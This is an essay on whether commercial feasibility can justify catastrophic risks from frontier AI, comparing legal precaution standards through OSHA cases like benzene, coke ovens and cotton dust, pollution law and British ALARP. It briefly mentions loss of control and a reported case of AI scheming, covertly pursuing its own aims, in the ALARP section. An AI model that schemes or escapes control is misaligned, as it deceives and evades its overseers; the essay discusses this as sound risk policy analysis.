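# Whether commercial feasibility can justify risks of catastrophic harm from frontier AI

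## The question and the three standards of precaution

Safety law has several standards for how far a dangerous activity must reduce its risks. Under the feasibility standard, common in American workplace and pollution law, an industry must cut its significant risks as far as it can without destroying itself, and it may continue to impose whatever risk remains. Regulators have applied this standard to activities such as milling cotton and refining petroleum. It is less clear that the standard could justify the risks of the most capable AI models, which could fall on millions of people with no connection to the companies that build them.

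Suppose a developer is about to release a new model, and its safety staff have designed a safeguard that would make a catastrophe less likely. Management agrees that the safeguard would work but says the company cannot pay for it and stay in business. May the company release the model without it? Under a feasibility standard, the answer could be yes. Other standards in the same body of law give the company's finances less weight or none, and some would require the company to withhold the model.

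### Frontier AI and the harms at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose model as one that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, from writing software to operating a computer. Developers first train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, then refine it in further rounds and connect it to other software. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

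The developer's decisions about release and scaling matter most for the risks. Release means making a model available outside the company, either through a service that the company controls or by publishing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. Scaling means training a more capable model with more computing power, more data or automated research. Scaling can be dangerous even without release, because companies often use their newest systems internally first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on this internal use than about how they decide on public releases.

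Catastrophic harm here means mass death or damage on a comparable scale, up to human extinction. People could cause it by misusing a model to make biological or chemical weapons or to carry out cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make such weapons. The other main route is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

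Nobody can estimate the likelihood of catastrophic harm from frontier AI from a record of past disasters. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the potential consequences as severe, but notes that the evidence comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert assessments. Any probability given for an AI catastrophe is therefore a judgement, which weakens any rule that depends on such a number.

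Developers are already arguing about cases like the one above. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills 2026), a November 2026 report for the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some employees want to reserve future models for internal use, and others want the companies to stop training new ones. Researchers and employees also told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Anonymous worry is poor evidence of how large the risk is, but better evidence that people close to these decisions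 expect cost to affect the outcome.

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities but respond differently when a model crosses one. Some do not release the model, while others strengthen its safeguards. In US aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and airlines and manufacturers have to meet it.

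### Three standards

In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, the legal scholar Keating (2018) distinguishes three standards that American law uses to set the level of precaution.

Under the cost-benefit standard, whoever creates a risk must take precautions until the next precaution would cost more than the harm it prevents. Regulators who apply this standard have to measure lives and costs on the same scale, normally money.

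The feasibility standard requires an industry to keep reducing a significant risk until the risk becomes insignificant or further reduction would endanger the activity itself. A regulator must show that the industry can bear the expense, but not that the lives saved are worth the money. Waisman, another legal scholar, sets the limit where further reduction would threaten the industry's existence or competitive stability. The remaining risk can be serious. When American regulators limited cotton dust in textile mills, they knew that the permitted level would still give some workers byssinosis, a disabling lung disease.

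Under the safe-level standard, an industry must reduce the risk until no significant risk of devastating injury remains, whatever the cost, and must give up the activity if it cannot do so. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, for instance, allows pesticide residue on food only where there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". The standard does allow very small risks. One provision of the Clean Air Act sets the goal of reducing the added lifetime cancer risk for the person most exposed to an emission to below one in a million.

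Both the feasibility standard and the safe-level standard depend on the idea of a significant risk, meaning a risk of serious harm large enough to trigger a duty to reduce it. The US Supreme Court required such a threshold in a 1980 case about benzene, reasoning that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk. Keating argues that no number alone can determine whether a risk is significant, because that also depends on how grave the harm is and how far the risk stands out from the ordinary risks of the activity.

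The choice of standard can change the outcome of a real case. A hospital technologist named Green, who wore up to 40 pairs of latex gloves a shift, developed a severe allergy and then asthma. Doctors did not yet know that latex allergy was possible, and finding out sooner would have been very expensive, so a test that weighed costs against benefits would probably have cleared the manufacturer. The Wisconsin court instead asked whether an ordinary user would have expected the danger, and Green won. Keating reads the decision as product liability law's version of the safe-level standard.

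Normally the safe-level standard permits the least risk and the cost-benefit standard the most, with the feasibility standard in between. Keating adds in a footnote that this order may not always hold, because some activities may not be worth their risks at all. A cost-benefit standard would end such an activity, while a feasibility standard would let it continue with every precaution that would not shut it down. Keating treats this as a side issue, using the example of climbing without ropes, but it may be the central case for frontier AI, as some arithmetic shows.

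### An invented example

Every figure in this example is invented except the value of a life. An industry earns $100 billion a year in revenue and $10 billion in profit. It plans a release that carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that would kill a million people, which comes to 100 expected deaths. Precaution A, say filters on dangerous requests, costs $0.5 billion and halves the risk. Precaution B, say a long delay for testing followed by tightly restricted access, costs another $4 billion and brings the expected deaths down to 5. Both precautions make the event less likely but don't change how many people it would kill.

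| Precautions taken | Total cost | Chance of the event | Expected deaths | Profit left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $10 billion |
| A | $0.5 billion | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | $9.5 billion |
| A and B | $4.5 billion | 1 in 200,000 | 5 | $5.5 billion |

To apply the cost-benefit standard, a regulator needs a value for each death avoided. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as the base year. Such figures reflect what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, not the price of a particular person's life. Precaution A costs $500 million and saves 50 expected lives, worth $710 million, so the industry must take it. Precaution B costs $4 billion and saves another 45, worth $639 million, so the industry may leave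 it out. The release then goes ahead with 50 expected deaths if it brings society more than $710 million, the value the standard assigns to those deaths.

The feasibility standard probably requires both precautions, because together they cost 4.5% of revenue and 45% of profit, which leaves the industry profitable. This is uncertain because American workplace regulators once rejected a limit on a toxic substance in electroplating that would have cost that industry 65% of its profits, though only 2.7% of its revenue. The hypothetical industry would lose a smaller share of profit but a larger share of revenue, and much would depend on whether it could raise its prices.

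Now suppose a safe-level rule caps the chance of the event at one in a million. Even with both precautions, the chance is five times the cap, so the industry is not allowed to release the model. It can keep selling the models it already has.

That last result depends on what the cap applies to. The one-in-a-million figure in the Clean Air Act limits individual risk, the chance that a given person is harmed. If the million victims could be anyone among the world's eight billion people, the release without precautions gives each person a 1 in 80 million chance of dying, which is one-eightieth of the cap. A cap on individual risk would therefore allow this release, and only a cap on societal risk, the chance of an event that harms many people at once, would prohibit it.

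The cost-benefit verdict is also easily overturned. Precaution B becomes worth its price once the initial chance of the event rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,600. Without a record of past events, two careful experts could easily disagree by more than that. And if the event would kill everyone instead of a million people, the cost-benefit standard can become stricter than the feasibility standard, reversing their usual order. With both precautions in place and the same odds, the release would still carry 40,000 expected deaths, valued at $568 billion under the cost-benefit standard, more than five times the industry's revenue. That standard would forbid the release unless its gains exceeded that sum, while a feasibility standard would allow it as long as the industry had taken every precaution it could afford.

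Some safety engineers think the arithmetic fails here. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that a system is safe, says that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the risk would appear to be infinite. To avoid this problem, the paper suggests the British principle of reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and stopping where the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This doesn't seem to help, because if the harm is infinite, no finite cost of making it less likely is disproportionate. The principle gives a usable answer only after someone has put a finite value on the catastrophe, which is the step in dispute.

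### What "commercially feasible" can mean

The developer who cannot afford the safeguard may be making any of several claims, and the answer often turns on which.

The claim may be that the safeguard is technologically infeasible, because no method exists or none will by the planned release date. Mills reports, for example, that researchers have not found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models. The less anyone knows about how to make a model safe, the less the feasibility standard can require, and the more risk it leaves in place. A regulator can avoid that result by treating delay as a precaution. Waiting for a method is always technically possible, so the dispute is then over whether the industry can afford to wait.

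The developer may instead mean that it cannot afford the safeguard. American courts judge affordability for an industry as a whole, and they have upheld rules that would close some of its weaker firms. Suppose a small developer in the invented industry has $5 billion in revenue and $100 million in profit. If the two precautions cost it 4.5% of revenue, the same share as everyone else, it pays $225 million and runs at a loss. It may be right that it cannot pay and survive, but the feasibility standard can still require the precautions.

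In business, "not commercially feasible" often means only that a product would no longer earn enough to be worth the trouble. An executive in the example could say this of precautions that cut the industry's profit from $10 billion to $5.5 billion. The employees who fear that developers will put profit ahead of safety are worried about this sense of the phrase. Under the feasibility standard, infeasibility in this sense doesn't excuse a developer from taking precautions. Profit does matter under that standard, because regulators treat a rule that would leave a whole industry unprofitable as a threat to its survival, but the industry in the example would still earn billions.

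The word "activity" is similarly loose. If the activity that must survive is the release of one particular model, then any safeguard that makes the release not worth doing destroys the activity, and the standard would excuse developers from almost every expensive safeguard. The activities in Keating's examples are whole lines of business, such as milling cotton, refining petroleum and growing crops. On that reading, the standard would excuse a developer only if the safeguard threatened frontier AI as an industry, and the loss of one model or one company would not be enough.

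## How regulators decide that a precaution is feasible

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, has applied the feasibility standard to toxic substances since the 1970s, and industries have often sued over the resulting limits. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires OSHA to set limits under which no employee will suffer "material impairment of health", even after a working life of exposure, but only "to the extent feasible". *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the Harvard Law Review, reports that Congress added the last phrase after a senator warned that the original wording could close every business in the country.

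Courts require OSHA to first find that workers face a significant risk, then show that the industry has or can develop a way to reduce it, and that the industry would survive the cost.

### Finding a significant risk

Benzene, a chemical used in motor fuel, solvents and detergents, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 OSHA cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million and relied instead on its general policy for carcinogens, which was to presume that no exposure is safe and set the limit as low as the industry could manage. The petroleum industry sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court threw out the new limit.

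Justice Stevens's lead opinion in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) said that OSHA must show that existing exposure more likely than not poses a significant risk before it asks what is feasible, and that it had not done so. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. These figures differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left the agency to decide where between them a risk becomes significant, writing that the requirement "is not a mathematical straitjacket".

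The benzene evidence fell inside that range. An industry witness had estimated that workers' exposures at the time, often well below the old limit, would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a working life of 45 years, that comes to at most 15 deaths, or 1 worker in 2,000. The Court objected that OSHA had asked some employers to spend heavily without finding whether such a risk was significant, and it did not decide that question itself. The opinion put the initial cost at refineries that produced benzene at $82,000 per worker protected.

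This first step could stop an AI regulator before it considered feasibility. OSHA had argued that industry should have to prove a carcinogen safe, but Stevens put the burden of proof on the agency. In a later decision about cottonseed oil mills, OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower dust limits would reduce. Yet according to the Department of Justice, medical experts agreed that the dust had biological effects like those of textile dust, and all of them recommended medical surveillance of the workers. An AI regulator could easily find too little evidence of catastrophic risk as well, because estimates of its probability rest on capability tests and expert judgement.

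Stevens allowed for poor evidence. The agency need not calculate an exact probability, and it may use assumptions that err on the side of too much protection, as long as reputable scientists support them. An AI regulator could probably base a finding on such assumptions, though developers would present reputable scientists who disagree.

A harder problem is that the one-in-a-thousand figure describes individual risk. An AI release that was certain to kill a million people at random would give each person in the world only a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying. That is well under the level in Stevens's petrol example, yet no reasonable regulator would call the release safe. The benzene test works for a defined group of workers who breathe the same air for decades. For frontier AI, a regulator would need a threshold for societal risk, which the benzene opinion doesn't provide.

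### Whether the industry can achieve the reduction

Once OSHA has found a significant risk, it must show that a stricter limit is technologically feasible. Courts have let it set limits that no company had yet met. The clearest example is its limit on emissions from coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking. Gas leaks from the ovens, and men who had worked on top of them for five years or more were dying of lung cancer at ten times the normal rate. In 1976 OSHA limited harmful particles from the ovens to 0.15 milligrams per cubic metre of air.

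The main evidence came from a US Steel plant in Fairfield, Alabama, which experts considered the cleanest in the country. Government scientists took about fifty measurements there over three days, and only a third were below the proposed limit. The steel companies concluded that if the cleanest plant could comply only a third of the time, older plants had no chance of complying.

In *American Iron and Steel Institute v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1978), Judge Rosenn upheld the limit anyway. Exposure in every type of job at Fairfield had been below the limit on at least one day, and the plant had not yet installed all the controls that the rule required. At a Pennsylvania plant, new controls had cut exposure in one job from 6.4 milligrams to 0.38. Rosenn also relied on an earlier vinyl chloride case, in which a court upheld a limit that no plant had met and told the companies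 they needed "more faith in their own technological potentialities".

Regulators can set standards that require technology not yet in use, which lawyers call technology-forcing. The usual test of feasibility comes from *United Steelworkers v. Marshall*, a 1980 case about airborne lead. The necessary technology must either be in use already or, in the words quoted in *OSHA's Feasibility Policy*, have "been conceived" and be "reasonably capable of experimental refinement and distribution within the standard's deadlines". OSHA only has to show that a typical firm could probably meet the limit in most of its operations, and a company that tries and fails can later use that as a defence. For lead smelters, OSHA relied partly on a process that existed only in the laboratory, and gave the companies ten years to comply.

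Even in that case, the court did not defer to OSHA on everything. It upheld most of the lead rule but sent back OSHA's feasibility findings for a number of other industries for more work. Six of those industries were still contesting the revised findings when the D.C. Circuit (1991) considered the matter again more than a decade later.

The coke-oven ruling also struck down OSHA's order that any company that installed all the required controls and still exceeded the limit keep researching until it found something that worked. Rosenn held that the agency could require technology "looming on today's horizon", but that the statute gave it no power to make employers invent technology, and that nobody could judge the feasibility of research with no defined end. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator could push developers to improve filters on dangerous requests, which already exist. It could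 not demand a method for controlling far more capable models if nobody has conceived of one, so delay would be the only precaution left.

Long deadlines are also harder to justify for frontier AI than for lead or coke fumes, which do their damage over years. For those hazards, a limit that takes effect in ten years still prevents most of the harm to younger workers, and respirators can protect people in the meantime. A catastrophe from AI could happen during the grace period, so technology-forcing would make sense for frontier AI only if some interim protection, such as tightly restricted access, kept the risk low while developers worked on the permanent one.

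In practice OSHA has used much less power than the courts gave it. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* examines several of the agency's rules and finds that OSHA normally counts only methods that are "commonly known, readily available" and already in some use in the affected industries. It then asks whether those methods would meet the exposure limit in most operations most of the time. The agency relies mainly on site visits and industry surveys, which show what companies already do. It also leaves respirators out of the analysis, although it requires workers to wear them where other controls fall short. Large risks remained under three of the rules the paper examines.

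| Substance | Previous limit | New limit | Extra cancer deaths OSHA expected at the new limit, per 1,000 workers over 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadmium | 100 micrograms per cubic metre (fumes), 200 (dust) | 5 micrograms per cubic metre | 3 to 15 |
| 1,3-Butadiene | 1,000 parts per million | 1 part per million | 1.3 to 8.1 |
| Hexavalent chromium | 52 micrograms per cubic metre | 5 micrograms per cubic metre | 10 to 45 |

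Every figure in the last column is above one in a thousand, and OSHA called the remaining risks from butadiene and chromium "clearly significant". For cadmium, it hoped that medical checks and cautious employers would remove the remaining risk. In all three cases, the agency stopped there because it judged that ordinary engineering could go no further. An AI regulator that drew its evidence from developers' current practice would probably end up in the same position, with a standard that in practice requires what the better companies already do, even if its wording demands everything possible.

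### Whether the industry can bear the cost

The economic feasibility requirement protects industries, and individual companies only incidentally. Under an earlier decision on asbestos, which Rosenn quotes, a rule can be feasible even if it is burdensome, cuts profits or puts an employer out of business, particularly one that has lagged behind its competitors on safety. A rule becomes infeasible when it would cause "massive dislocation". The court in the asbestos case also considered whether a rule would wreck an industry's competitive stability, for instance by leaving the market to a few large firms.

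The question about competition could matter for frontier AI because the industry has only a handful of leading companies. Losing a few weak textile mills out of hundreds changes little, but losing one of these companies might alter the industry's competitive structure. The *Steelworkers* court accepted that a firm could defend itself by proving that its own closure would have that effect. A leading AI developer could make this argument more plausibly than a small mill could, but it would still have to show that the precaution would close it and that competition among the remaining companies would change substantially.

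As a rough first screen, OSHA presumes that an industry can afford a rule that would cost it less than 1% of its revenue and less than 10% of its profit. Otherwise, the agency looks more closely at whether companies could raise prices, how much their costs have varied in the past and whether they could drop the affected work. An industry can exceed the thresholds and still have to comply. When OSHA set its limit for hexavalent chromium, a metal compound used in plating and pigments, costs exceeded 1% of revenue in nine industries and 10% of profit in twenty-two. According to *OSHA's Feasibility Policy*, the agency found the limit feasible for all of them.

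OSHA had originally proposed a stricter limit, 1 microgram per cubic metre instead of 5, but the cost to electroplaters was a problem. These are mostly small workshops that put metal coatings on other companies' products. The stricter limit would have cost them 2.7% of their revenue, equal to 65% of their profit. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Hexavalent Chromium* (2006) explains that costs on this scale could have jeopardised the industry's competitive structure.

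If 2.7% of revenue equals 65% of profit, the industry's profit is about 4.2% of revenue. At that margin, a precaution that costs only 0.4% of revenue reaches the threshold of 10% of profit, well before it reaches the revenue threshold. In an industry with a 10% margin, the two thresholds coincide, because 10% of profit is 1% of revenue. With a 30% margin, 2.7% of revenue would be only 9% of profit. The same precaution, preventing the same number of deaths, can therefore be infeasible in a low-margin industry and easily affordable in a high-margin one. The screen doesn't work for an industry that runs at a loss.

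OSHA also concluded that many workplaces other than electroplating shops, above all those that do welding, could not reach 1 microgram without putting large numbers of workers in respirators. It therefore chose 5 micrograms, and acknowledged that even this limit would have a "very significant adverse economic impact" on the plating shops. Under a later settlement, shops that installed engineering controls by the end of 2008, before the general deadline in 2010, could postpone some of the respirator requirements.

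An industry may be able to afford a precaution that costs more than its yearly profits if it can pass the cost on to customers. Estimates of the yearly cost of OSHA's coke oven rule ran from $240 million to $1.28 billion, while OSHA put the combined after-tax earnings of twelve steel producers at more than $857 million a year. OSHA nevertheless said the industry could afford the rule even at the higher estimate, and the court agreed. Steel prices would have risen by only about half of one percent, and no industry witness had testified that the rule threatened the industry's existence.

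### The cotton dust case

Byssinosis begins with a tight chest on Mondays, when textile workers return to the dust after a weekend off. With longer exposure, the symptoms spread to other days and eventually become permanent. The worst form, known as brown lung, is irreversible and often disabling, and it can contribute to death from heart failure. In the 1970s, at least 35,000 current and former American cotton mill workers, or 1 in 12, had brown lung, and an estimated 100,000 had byssinosis to some degree.

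In 1978 OSHA limited cotton dust to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air in yarn manufacturing, 750 in weaving and the preparation of yarn for it, and 500 in other cotton processes. The industry had asked for 500 in yarn manufacturing, and the textile workers' union had petitioned for 100. *Supreme Court Upholds OSHA's Cotton Dust Standard, Deals Setback to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), an analysis in the Environmental Law Reporter, reports that OSHA expected at least the mildest grade of byssinosis in 25% of yarn workers at 500 micrograms, 13% at 200 and 7% at 100. The agency rejected 100 because it thought the industry lacked the technology to reach it. For weaving, it doubted that engineering could achieve a limit below 750 even with massive spending.

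The industry took the rule to the Supreme Court and argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the rule's costs and benefits. The Court disagreed by five votes to three. In *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan*, Justice Brennan (1981) started from the dictionary definition of "feasible", which is "capable of being done". He concluded that Congress had already weighed the costs and benefits by placing workers' health above every consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable. If OSHA also had to weigh costs against benefits, he reasoned, that second weighing would always decide the outcome, and the word "feasible" in the statute would have no effect. For example, if cost-benefit analysis supported a limit of 1,000 micrograms and feasibility analysis supported 500, the agency would have to choose 1,000.

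The Court still had to decide whether the mills could pay. OSHA estimated the total cost at $656.5 million, using the industry's own figures because the companies had refused to release more detailed data. A consultant expected a stricter version of the rule to cost $2.7 billion and concluded that even this would not seriously threaten the industry. Prices would rise, and consumption of cotton yarn would fall by 1.68%. If the mills could not raise prices at all, five of the six yarn-making operations would still earn a positive return. OSHA expected some marginal employers to close, and the Court accepted that.

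Two of the three dissenters attacked the idea of feasibility itself. Justice Rehnquist, joined by Chief Justice Burger, called the statutory phrase a "legislative mirage" that gave the agency no real guidance. The criticism has some merit, because deciding what was "capable of being done" took judgement as well as facts. OSHA had to decide how many closures an industry could absorb, how long it should have to adapt and how far to trust an engineer's forecast. Those judgements determined whether 7%, 13% or 25% of yarn workers would fall ill.

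The ruling also covers only toxic materials and harmful physical agents. The Environmental Law Reporter's analysis notes that OSHA may still weigh costs against benefits in rules about safety hazards. Nordstrom (1983), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis under OSHA*, likewise treats safety standards and enforcement as outside the two Supreme Court decisions. An AI catastrophe would resemble an explosion more than years of breathing dust, so even the statute behind the cotton dust case doesn't clearly require a feasibility test for that kind of harm.

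### Best available technology

American pollution law has a standard similar to feasibility. Under the Clean Water Act, factories that discharge toxic pollutants must meet the level achievable with the "best available technology economically achievable". The Environmental Protection Agency finds the best-performing plants, works out what their equipment can do, checks that the industry can afford it and makes that performance the limit for everyone. The agency doesn't have to show that the cleaner water is worth the money. The Clean Air Act has a similar rule for hazardous pollutants. As quoted by Keating, it requires "the maximum degree of reduction in emissions" that the agency finds achievable after taking cost into account.

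Under these rules, the Environmental Protection Agency can apply the technology requirement without first proving that a particular factory's discharge poses a significant risk, which is the step on which OSHA lost the benzene case. This approach is attractive for frontier AI because anyone with access can compare two companies' safeguards, even though nobody can measure the odds of a catastrophe. Under a similar rule, if one developer screened requests about biological weapons thoroughly and stayed in business, the others would have to match it.

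A rule based on the best available technology may not require good enough safeguards. If no developer can reliably control its most capable model, the rule lets all of them go ahead with inadequate controls. Regulators can at least measure how much of a pollutant a factory's equipment removes, whereas a safeguard against rare misuse might look excellent until it fails.

For offshore drilling, where the main worry is sudden equipment failure, Congress wrote a rule that combines a feasibility test with a cost-benefit test. Brennan quotes it as a contrast to OSHA's statute. Operators must use the best and safest technologies that are economically feasible, except where the extra benefits are "clearly insufficient" to justify the extra costs. If the costs and benefits are close, operators must still take the precaution.

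### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British safety law also weights the comparison in favour of precaution, and it sets a limit on risk. If a risk is above that limit, the activity must stop or change, whatever the cost. Below the limit, whoever creates the risk must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and may reject a further precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

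Under figures published in 2001, the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, treats a yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable and does not usually press for further reductions. The duty to take every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk applies mainly between these levels. For societal risk, the regulator suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years.

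The Health and Safety Executive has never fixed a ratio at which cost becomes grossly disproportionate. In evidence to the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, it suggested that costs might run to three times the benefits where workers were at risk, and from two to ten times for the public, depending on how high the risk was. In the invented AI release described earlier, Precaution B, the long delay with restricted access, cost $4 billion and saved lives valued at $639 million, a ratio of just over six. The industry could leave it out under a multiple of three but would have to take it under a multiple of ten.

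*Clear, Compelling Arguments* proposes a version for frontier AI in which a developer would look for ways to eliminate each hazard, reduce what it could not eliminate and document the remaining risk. A "risk owner" would then decide whether to accept that risk or spend more to reduce it. One of the paper's examples is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that a training method had cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and the paper suggests that the developer might accept the remaining risk.

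This is a sensible discipline for engineers, because a developer that has to write down which risks it is accepting, and why, will find them harder to ignore. But the term "risk owner" suits a company risking its own plant better than one risking other people's lives. The paper also acknowledges that frontier AI, unlike older industries, has no established standards from which to derive specific safety requirements. Without such standards, "reasonably practicable" could mean whatever the developer considers reasonable.

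The gross disproportion test is even harder to apply when the harm could be extinction. Treating the loss as infinite gives no usable answer, so this example values each of eight billion lives at the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses. Extinction would then be a loss of about $114 quadrillion, even without counting future generations. A precaution that lowered its probability by one in a million would be worth $114 billion, more than the invented industry's yearly revenue. If a cost had to exceed ten times the benefit to be grossly disproportionate, the industry could refuse that precaution only if it cost more than $1.1 trillion. The test would no longer depend on what a developer could afford, and the developer would have to take every effective precaution or withhold the model.

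If the same precaution lowers the probability by only one in a billion, the figure falls to $1.1 billion, and the industry can again argue that the precaution costs too much. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million improvement from a one-in-a-billion improvement by testing a model. The principle therefore makes the developer's duty depend almost entirely on a number that experts would have to guess, and if the developer is the risk owner, it chooses those experts.

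The British ceiling doesn't fix the calculation either. If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability that it happens, so the limit for individuals would rule out any AI system with a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 10,000. Below that, the system would be tolerable once the developer had taken every precaution whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The societal limit is commonly extended to larger accidents by lowering the tolerable frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. On that basis, an accident that killed a million people could happen no more than once in 100 million years, and extinction no more than once in 800 billion, which is 80 million times stricter than the individual limit. The regulator drew up its figures for factories, railways and power stations, and they provide no basis for choosing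 which ceiling should apply to a risk of this kind.

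## The case for letting feasibility set the limit

A feasibility rule lets an industry impose risks that it cannot afford to remove, but it can also require spending that looks absurdly high for the number of lives saved. Its defenders therefore think it comes close to ranking lives above money, although it can seem to do the opposite. They would stop short of closing an industry because of what closure would do to people.

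### Spread costs and concentrated losses

The legal scholar Driesen, in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011), asks whether a regulator should make an industry pay $10 million to save one worker from a painful death from cancer. The answer depends on who ends up paying. If the industry sells a million television sets a year, it can add $10 to the price of each without leaving any buyer much worse off, so the regulator should require the precaution. But if the same $10 million would close much of the industry and put 10,000 people out of work, Driesen thinks a regulator could reasonably either insist on saving the life or decline to. Driesen makes this modest claim in reply to Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, who see no moral justification for the feasibility standard.

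A simple cost-benefit test gives the same answer in both cases, because the cost is $10 million in each. In 2011 that was more than the value American agencies normally placed on one life, so the precaution would have failed the test even at $10 a television. At the Department of Transportation's current figure of $14.2 million, it would pass even if 10,000 jobs were lost, unless the regulator counted the harm to the workers separately.

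*Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection* (Driesen, 2005), an earlier article, set out the reasoning behind the example as a "concentration principle". A small total loss can devastate people if it falls on only a few of them, while a large one spread over many people may hardly affect anyone. A cost of $100 million a year is $1 each when spread over 100 million people. Companies usually spread the cost of regulation through small price rises, and sometimes they avoid it. When governments began to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, many companies that had thought them essential switched to soap and water and saved money.

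Pollution concentrates harm, because it gives one person cancer and leaves the neighbours healthy. Driesen therefore wants regulators to reduce pollution as far as they can while the costs remain spread out, and to stop where plant closures would become widespread, because closures concentrate the costs on workers. People who lose their jobs also lose colleagues, savings and a sense of control over their lives, harms that buyers don't suffer when they pay slightly more for a television. Driesen cites studies in which people who had lost their jobs remained less happy even after finding new work.

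In practice, the prospect of plant closures rarely limits regulation. Driesen found that, in the court cases that gave a figure, agencies usually expected 0 to 3% of plants to close, though the figure reached 14% for a few exceptionally dirty industries. The feasibility principle therefore usually supports strict regulation.

Driesen goes too far in claiming that widely spread costs "simply deserve no weight" beside grave harms to individuals. Waisman (2016), in *Equity and Feasibility Regulation*, objects that taking $1 from each of 100,000 people is still a loss of $100,000, which anyone who cares about total well-being has to count. Waisman thinks Driesen's argument is really about fairness between people, and recasts it as comparing what each worker gains with what each buyer pays.

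In the chromium rule, for example, a worker's yearly risk of fatal lung cancer was 1 in 769 at a limit of 10 micrograms and 1 in 1,521 at 5 micrograms. By standard valuations, that reduction was worth $4,369 a year to each worker. The stricter limit cost an extra $112 million, or $112 each if a million consumers shared it. This version of the argument gives small costs some weight and still supports the stricter limit. It also implies that a regulator should not require a precaution that costs each buyer more than it is worth to each worker.

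### Benefits of comparable importance

Keating begins with fairness and objects that cost-benefit analysis treats society as if it were one person. A person can sensibly accept a risk for a reward when both are their own. When a mill's customers get cheaper cloth and a worker gets brown lung, the customers' gain does nothing for the worker. A shipowner can pay afterwards for damage to a dock, but no payment can make up for ruined lungs, so the terms on which people expose others to such a risk have to be fair from the start.

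Keating also gives physical harm priority over ordinary benefits, because almost any life plan requires a working body, whereas the value of most benefits depends on who receives them. People already judge harms differently from other losses. For example, a business owner may bankrupt a competitor by fair means but may not break the competitor's finger, even though most people would rather have a broken finger than go bankrupt.

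Keating illustrates how the two ideas work together with an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. While millions of people watch a televised match, transmitting equipment falls on a technician and pins him in agony. Rescuers can save his life only by interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes, and the match has another hour to run. If enough viewers would each pay a little to keep watching, a cost-benefit analysis could favour leaving him there. Keating argues that no number of disappointed viewers adds up to a harm like the technician's. People who pay slightly more for cloth because mills have to control their dust are in the same position as the viewers.

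Therefore, only a benefit of comparable importance can justify a significant risk of death or disabling injury. This still allows some trade-offs. In a later reply to critics, Keating rejects the assumption that people must choose between economic efficiency and banning every trade-off that puts lives at risk.

Higher crop yields fail the test, at least in a rich country. Farmers who leave more pesticide on food may harvest more from each acre, but the result is extra wealth that nobody's health depends on. In a country too poor to feed everyone, the extra food would be as urgent as protection from the pesticide, so the same risk might be acceptable.

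### Why the loss of an industry might qualify

Keating thinks the loss of a major industry is important enough to pass, partly because the people most at risk often depend on the industry for their living. Textile workers breathe the dust, but they also lose their jobs if the mills close. Anyone without independent wealth needs a job to live decently, so closure might hurt a worker more than the remaining risk does. Keating admits that this depends on how hard it is to find another job, which feasibility analysis does not examine.

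Another reason to let feasibility set the limit is that the rest of society can depend on an industry. People have built their daily lives around petroleum, and Keating calls closing the refineries "essentially unthinkable", even though earlier societies lived without them and later ones probably will too. Keating acknowledges that the premise that society cannot do without an industry is controversial.

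The last reason is fairness between industries. If regulators closed the cotton mills because nobody could make them safe, they would have to close every other major industry that imposed similar risks. Society might cope with losing cotton milling alone, but it could not cope with losing most of its productive economy, and the workers the closures were supposed to protect would suffer too.

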